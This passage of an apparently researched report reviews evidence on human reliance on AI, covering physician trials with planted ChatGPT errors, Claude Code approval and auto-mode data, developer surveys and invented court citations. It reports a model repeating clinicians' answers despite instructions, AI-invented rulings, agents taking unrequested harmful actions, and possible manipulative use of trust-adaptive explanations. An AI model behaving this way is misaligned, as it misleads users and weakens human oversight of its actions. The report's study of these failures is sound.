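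Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, draws a related distinction between explanations that seem sensible to people and explanations that reflect how the model reached its answer. Many participants in a smaller study by Kim and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT's explanations showed how it had reached its answers. An inaccurate account of the model's workings matters more to a developer looking for the cause of an error than to a manager who is only checking the notice period, provided the explanation leads the manager to a clause that settles the question.

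### Support that adapts to the user's trust

Support that helps a user who trusts the system too little may harm one who trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore varied the support with the user's trust. Members of the public answered science questions, and physicians diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

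Trust predicted both kinds of error. Physicians accepted 26 percent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent when it was higher.

The system added an explanation supporting its answer when trust fell below 5, and gave reasons its answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. The supporting explanations cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent when trust was low, and the reasons for doubt raised decision accuracy by up to 20 percent when it was high. These are the best results from separate experiments, and the gains across all interactions were smaller. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the participating physicians less accurate.

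The researchers also tested the method on science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, giving these results at moments of low or high trust:

| Measure | Fixed support | Adaptive support |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final decisions that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

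Total inappropriate reliance is the share of right answers that people rejected plus the share of wrong answers that they accepted. It equals 100 minus discrimination, so discrimination rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points. These figures cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

The gain may have come partly from slowing people down, because those who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even without an explanation. Displaying "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

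The method is not ready for workplace use. It was tested on only 20 to 30 users per group, and it depended on people rating their trust and learning the right answer after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason instead estimated trust from the history of interactions, their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with users' own ratings. High trust may also be justified when the system is much more accurate than the user. A vendor could misuse the technique by showing only supporting reasons whenever a customer began to have doubts.

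### Choosing a system without knowing its quality

The manager also has to choose which assistant to rely on. Economists call a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) set up such a market for 330 people, who made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for right answers.

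Good systems were right about 90 percent of the time, while the bad ones, called "lemons", were much less reliable. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants knew nothing about the systems, and others saw an accuracy score for each. The score exposed only some of the lemons, because others scored well but had poor training data.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance of a lemon when choosing blindly | Chance of a lemon when choosing a system with a high accuracy score |
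|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 60% | 33% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% |

The results fit these chances, which follow from the experiment's design. People who saw the scores delegated about as often as those who didn't, but chose better systems. They earned more when there were three or six lemons, but not when there were nine. People who saw no scores learned little about how common lemons were, even though they saw after every decision whether it was right.

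Another group saw both the accuracy and the data quality of each system, with nine lemons in the market. They could identify the one good system with certainty, yet they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions and earned about a fifth less than they could have by delegating everything. Full information helped people avoid bad systems but did not prevent under-reliance on a good one. Erlei and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked the risk.

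The experiment did not include certificates from outside auditors. A reliable certificate could provide information that the accuracy score left out. However, the participants had no reason to doubt the scores they saw, while a real buyer may doubt a certificate or find that it covers an earlier version of the product.

### Remedies that raised discrimination

The most promising remedies gave people information that differed between right and wrong answers. Working links did this for factual questions, and well-calibrated confidence figures appear to have done the same for logic puzzles. Support matched to the user's trust improved decisions on science questions and diagnoses, but it required trust ratings that products do not normally collect. A plain warning produced one favourable result, on law-test questions. Neither the sceptical instruction nor the practice with faulty advice made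 people more selective. Accuracy scores helped people choose between systems as long as low-quality systems did not dominate the market, but they do not show which of a system's answers are wrong.

For contract summaries, this favours an assistant that links each term to its clause over one that gives longer explanations or more warnings. These experiments all ran for only one or two sessions, so the firm would need to test whether the benefit lasts. With the staff's agreement, it could plant a few known errors in old summaries every few months and count how many right and wrong statements the reviewers accept.

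## Clinical trials of reliance by physicians

Trials with physicians are a harder test of over-reliance than studies with online volunteers because physicians know the subject. They can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and their own experience, so if they still accept wrong advice, lack of knowledge can't fully explain it.

Medicine also has the best trials, because its researchers are used to randomly assigning people to groups, registering their plans in advance and having experts grade answers without knowing which group wrote them. When the cases are based on real patients, the graders can check answers against a known diagnosis.

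Experience only partly protects physicians from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

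### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

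Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

| Measure | No planted errors | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
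| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice available. If the errors affected only the other three, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

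Over-reliance doesn't explain the whole difference, however. One group received correct advice on the three altered cases, so a physician in the other group who rejected every planted error would still have lacked that help. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much harm the wrong advice did and whether using ChatGPT with these errors was worse than not using it.

### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

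The trial also doesn't isolate a bias towards machines, because wrong advice from a colleague might mislead physicians too.

To isolate a bias towards machines, researchers would need another group that saw the same recommendations, including the errors, attributed to a human specialist. Suppose physicians accepted 40 percent of the wrong diagnoses whether they were attributed to ChatGPT or the specialist. The problem would be how physicians handle advice in general, and teaching them about the weaknesses of AI might not help much. If they accepted 40 percent of the wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT but only 25 percent from the specialist, the 15-point difference would be evidence of a bias towards machines, provided that they didn't also accept more of ChatGPT's correct diagnoses.

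A randomized study of internal medicine faculty comes close to this design. The physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from, according to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). This is some reason to doubt that physicians have a special bias towards machines, but they could still accept mistakes from one source more often than from the other.

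The size of the effect matters more to patients than what it is called. A widely used model can repeat a mistake in thousands of hospitals and so mislead many more physicians than a mistaken colleague would.

### Four zones

How well a physician and an AI system can perform together depends on which of them is more accurate and whether their errors overlap. These two factors give four zones. Suppose one diagnoses 90 of 100 cases correctly and the other 75. If their errors overlap completely, both are wrong in 10 cases, but if their errors don't overlap, at least one of them is right in every case.

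| | Errors overlap | Errors don't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate | At most 90 right, by always following the AI | Up to 100 right, if the physician overrules only the AI's 10 errors |
| Physician more accurate | At most 90 right, by always ignoring the AI | Up to 100 right, if the physician accepts the AI's advice only on their own 10 errors |

Complementary performance is possible only in the right-hand column. Telling physicians to be more sceptical would be good advice in the bottom left zone but bad advice in the top left.

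The Qazi trial can't show which zone ChatGPT and these physicians belong in. It had no control group without access to ChatGPT, and the researchers chose the errors, so the results don't indicate whether ChatGPT's own mistakes overlap with those of physicians.

### A traffic light from other models

In June 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported a test of a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone's recommendations contained three planted errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues:

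- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations;
- a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families.

The physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light could help them tell a right recommendation from a wrong one, but the benchmark figure could not do so by itself because it was the same for every case. The traffic light therefore probably accounts for most of the difference, though the trial tested the two cues only together. The overall score also doesn't show how much of the difference came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from making better use of right advice.

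The method depends on the rating models detecting the adviser's errors. Models from other families were not especially likely to share errors that researchers had planted, but models' own mistakes are often correlated. If ChatGPT missed a rare disease because few texts describe it, the other three might miss it too. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and have less reason to look further than if there were no light.

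False reassurance of this kind can have a strong effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could revise their own answers.

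| Physician's view of the sources | Wrong at first, switched to CORA's right answer | Right at first, kept their answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports CORA's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |
| At least one source supports it | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |

Physicians were much more likely to take correct advice when its sources appeared to support it, but apparent support increased their willingness to abandon a correct answer even more. The second finding is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign the support at random, so physicians already persuaded by an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

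### AI as a first or second opinion

Physicians can also do badly by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone did significantly better than the physicians who used it. Its median score was 92 percent, compared with 74 percent for physicians using conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and again did not automatically outperform the model alone.

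One possible explanation was that the physicians had little practice in prompting. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a custom version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The trial involved 70 clinicians and used the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

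| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone, which seems to be the rounded median. Both ways of using the AI clearly beat conventional resources, but the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. The 75 percent is based on the second-opinion group's initial answers, so some of that group's gain may come from reconsidering the case.

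In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the clinician saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these decisions than those who saw it second.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. Clinicians in that group pasted in their own answers with the case, and the model tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. Physicians can get a more independent check by asking the model for its diagnosis before revealing their own, and they might write theirs down first to avoid being swayed.

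### Good advice that goes unused

The gap remained with a newer model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) used real questions that generalists had sent to specialists. In the trial, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated the benefit and harm of thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.

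Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, and the gap was larger between those who used it and those who didn't. But even the physicians with AI scored below many AI systems working alone, and they often left out valuable recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them. When they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case.

Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the omitted recommendations would have produced better plans than those of either the physicians or the AI as used. This is an upper limit, because the physicians would have had to pick out the good suggestions without seeing the specialists' ratings. Some omissions may not have been rejections, since a physician writing a short plan may leave out a step that seems too obvious to mention.

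The dermatology trial's published figures imply that CORA was right in about 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. Physicians were right 70.8 percent of the time alone and 82.6 percent with CORA's help, so they would have done better by copying all of CORA's answers. In 61 decisions, they started out wrong and did not take CORA's right advice. In 17, they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the second error, which may be more dangerous, but the first was more than three times as common. Physicians also kept a right answer against wrong advice in 31 decisions, all of which they would have got wrong by copying CORA.

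How often physicians agree with an AI system is a poor measure of either error. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of MRI scans, heart tracings, X-rays and endoscopy. Agreement between clinicians and the AI reached 81 percent, yet the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between the studies and was greatest for X-rays.

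With MRI scans, the clinicians tended to stick to their first answers. Campagner and colleagues measure this by dividing the odds that a clinician keeps a wrong answer despite right advice by the odds that they switch to the right advice. The ratio for MRI scans was 6.94, so clinicians kept the wrong answer far more often than they switched. A hospital that monitored only how often clinicians and AI agree could easily miss this, because they often agree on straightforward cases anyway.

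### Advice in a working clinic

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks. Written cases favour the model because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and recorded the relevant findings.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The 103 participants were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the primary care where physicians are scarce. For about half of the officers, GPT-4o analysed the notes they entered during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

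Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Officers with AI did record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

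An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, which signalled a critical concern. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of these decisions clinically unjustified. At least 634 of the 716 must have involved advice it considered safe, since it rated the advice neutral or worse in only 82 cases.

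This is strong evidence of under-reliance in ordinary practice, at least on serious warnings. It doesn't show why the officers didn't rely on them more. They may have lacked time, distrusted the system, or known something about the patient that wasn't in the notes, although the panel evidently didn't think this excused most of their decisions.

### Loss of skill

A physician who relies on AI for years may become worse at working without it, and therefore at catching its errors. The best evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths.

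In a Polish study by Budzyn and colleagues, experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections. The patients examined before and after the introduction differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 endoscopists, and two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

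A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
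|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's detection rate after it stopped using AI differed significantly from its rate before it started. But given the uncertainty in the estimate, the experienced group's rate could have fallen to about 23 percent or risen to about 31 percent, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did few examinations in the last phase, and the group was gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

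The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people work unaided again. Even a temporary loss would still be a problem for a hospital that uses AI every day, because its physicians' unaided skills would be weakest when the system failed.

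## Usage data, surveys and reported failures

Evidence about everyday reliance on AI comes from the clicks vendors record, survey answers and mistakes that someone happened to catch.

### What users of coding agents approve

The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent submitted for approval.

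Many users also set the agent to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

An approval rate can't show whether people have stopped paying attention to what they approve, though Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* may well be right that this "approval fatigue" occurs. Suppose two developers each get 1,000 requests, two of which would destroy data, and both approve 970. One rejects the two dangerous requests and 28 harmless ones, while the other rejects 30 harmless requests and approves both dangerous ones. Both have a 97% approval rate, and only someone who checks which requests were dangerous can tell which developer rejected them.

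A high approval rate can be sensible. If nearly every request is harmless, then under the checking rule most of them deserve little of the user's time.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed one permission request partway through a coding session to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

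If people approve 97 percent of ordinary requests and 86 percent of dangerous ones, they are only about 11 percentage points less likely to approve a request when it is dangerous. This figure is rough because the two rates come from different people. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

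Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including all but 6 of those that the testers refused. But a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for how many safe commands auto mode blocks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but it doesn't fully establish that auto mode is better than people at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

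Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and identified a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen the mode themselves, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

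Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. The 97 percent figure therefore applies to a setup that many users no longer have. Their reliance now shows mainly in which tasks they hand over and when they step in.

### How behaviour changes with experience

An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that people give an AI agent more freedom as they get used to it. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Among users with 750 sessions or more, the share was above 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

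These two trends are compatible. A developer who approves every step can stop a mistake by refusing approval, while one who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt the run. So experienced users may be supervising differently, not necessarily less.

Growing trust is only one possible reason for the rise in automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default. Some people may therefore have wanted the agent to have more independence from the start but taken a while to change the settings. Others who disliked the agent's work may have quit long before their 750th session. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, because stopping a disaster and stopping sound work each count as one interruption.

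### What developers say about trust

Surveys can ask people directly what they think of AI output, but the answers depend heavily on the options. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Fewer than half of the respondents (14,304) answered a question about how far they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
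| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that 87 percent of respondents have some trust in AI output, compared with 31 percent a year earlier. Trust probably didn't rise that much, because the question changed. The 2025 survey asked whether respondents trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 46 percent chose distrust, according to ADTmag (2026). A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 and checked all its code could give the most popular answer in 2026 without changing their mind.

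That answer hardly describes trust, because someone who checks the output before using it avoids most of the risk. Only 6.6 percent said they trusted AI with important decisions.

The survey is less informative about whether people verify AI answers. About 93 percent of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, but Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that only 16 percent were visiting the company's website more often to check where an AI answer came from. Respondents may check elsewhere, for instance by running the code.

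Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so they are not a random sample of developers. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, and they may be among the people who rely on AI most.

### Using what one distrusts

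Many developers use tools they say they distrust. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 79 percent of developers used AI tools in 2025 and 46 percent distrusted their accuracy. If both figures describe the same people, at least 25 percent did both (79 + 46 − 100). In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers who use Solidity, a programming language for blockchains, 88 percent used AI tools at least once a month and 45 percent expressed distrust in the output, so at least 33 percent did both.

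This is not necessarily careless, because developers can often check code easily by running it and seeing whether the tests pass. People may also avoid using AI for work where a mistake would be serious. In the 2026 survey, 67 percent of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

The same numbers could have less reassuring explanations. Some developers may use AI because their employers expect it or because they couldn't meet their deadlines without it. Others may express distrust in a survey but accept whatever the AI produces at the end of the workday. Researchers can't tell these groups apart with a survey unless they also observe the respondents at work.

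Complaints about errors are also ambiguous. In 2025, 66 percent of respondents said they ran into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". They had to notice those errors to report them, so the figure is partly evidence that people check.

### Counting invented court cases

Courts keep an unusually good public record of over-reliance on AI. When a lawyer cites a ruling that does not exist, anyone with a legal database can confirm the error, and the judge may describe it in a published decision. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, had collected 2,334 such cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

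With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. In most of the entries from spring 2026, nobody established which tool the person used, and the judge inferred AI use from the invented citation.

Other collections have different totals because they use different criteria. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's count includes other kinds of undisclosed AI use, such as a police officer telling Microsoft's Copilot to write a "tear-jerking" victim statement. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries for the whole United Kingdom by late October, but it goes back further and includes suspected and disputed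 cases.

None of these totals is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin's 2,334 cases would be alarming if there were 20,000 such filings, but reassuring if there were 20 million. He thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Without that number, error rates can't be compared between groups either. People without a lawyer account for 64 percent of Lee's entries and lawyers for 18 percent, but as Lee warns, this doesn't show that either group makes errors more often. About two thirds of Charlotin's cases in October were American (1,492 of 2,184, according to Vaquill, 2026), but this is partly because US court records are easier to search.

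The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counts 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. Some of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. His database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and had grown by 1,622 by late November 2026. The 2026 figures, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to only 1,390. If they go by the date of the decision, at least 232 of the added decisions were made before 2026, and Charlotin may yet find more from the recent quarters too.

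### How two inventions got through

An invented ruling can get past several trained readers. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes how this happened at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. In an extradition case, a CPS lawyer cited two nonexistent rulings in a document opposing the appeals, and a barrister for the CPS then repeated them in a second document. The court had both documents when it considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed, and nobody noticed the false citations. The barrister eventually questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did.

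The second error occurred in the CPS's prosecution of a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at the age of 11. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor reviewed the case and decided to continue, citing a nonexistent ruling three times in her written reasons. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the problem after the CPS disclosed the written reasons to them in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search.

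Looking up the rulings in a legal database would have exposed both errors in a few minutes. After the extradition case, CPS managers spent far longer reviewing 78 other cases by the same lawyer. They found no similar problems and judged the lawyer's work to be good, so general carelessness is not an obvious explanation. The CPS said the main cause was human error in failing to verify the rulings. Lee suggests that an error like this survives in the file because later readers see the citation more than once and assume somebody has already checked it.

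Neither invention changed the result. The court rejected the extradition appeals on other grounds. In the boy's case, the judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The harm was lost time and damage to the CPS's credibility.

### When the error reaches the decision

The harm is greater when the person deciding the case relies on invented authorities. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Charlotin lists four invented rulings and one invented scholarly work. In May the Supreme Court of the US state of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in Hannah Payne's case and sent the case back. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI in that case. The parties in both cases faced more litigation because of errors that a search of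 a legal database would have revealed.

Checking would usually have been worth the money for the lawyers as well. In April, the Supreme Court of Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200 for a filing that contained five invented rulings and three false quotations. If looking up eight references takes 40 minutes and an hour of the lawyer's time is worth $300, the check costs $200, so it is worth doing if it prevents such a penalty more than about 1.2 percent of the time. Lawyers who use specialist software still need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which AI tools that search legal databases before answering hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, though many such errors misdescribe real rulings.

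Errors in court filings are also more likely to be found than most errors, because the opposing lawyer gains from finding them. A contract summary that a purchasing manager sends to the finance director has no such reader, since the supplier never sees it. If the summary gives the wrong notice period, the firm may find out only when it tries to leave the contract.
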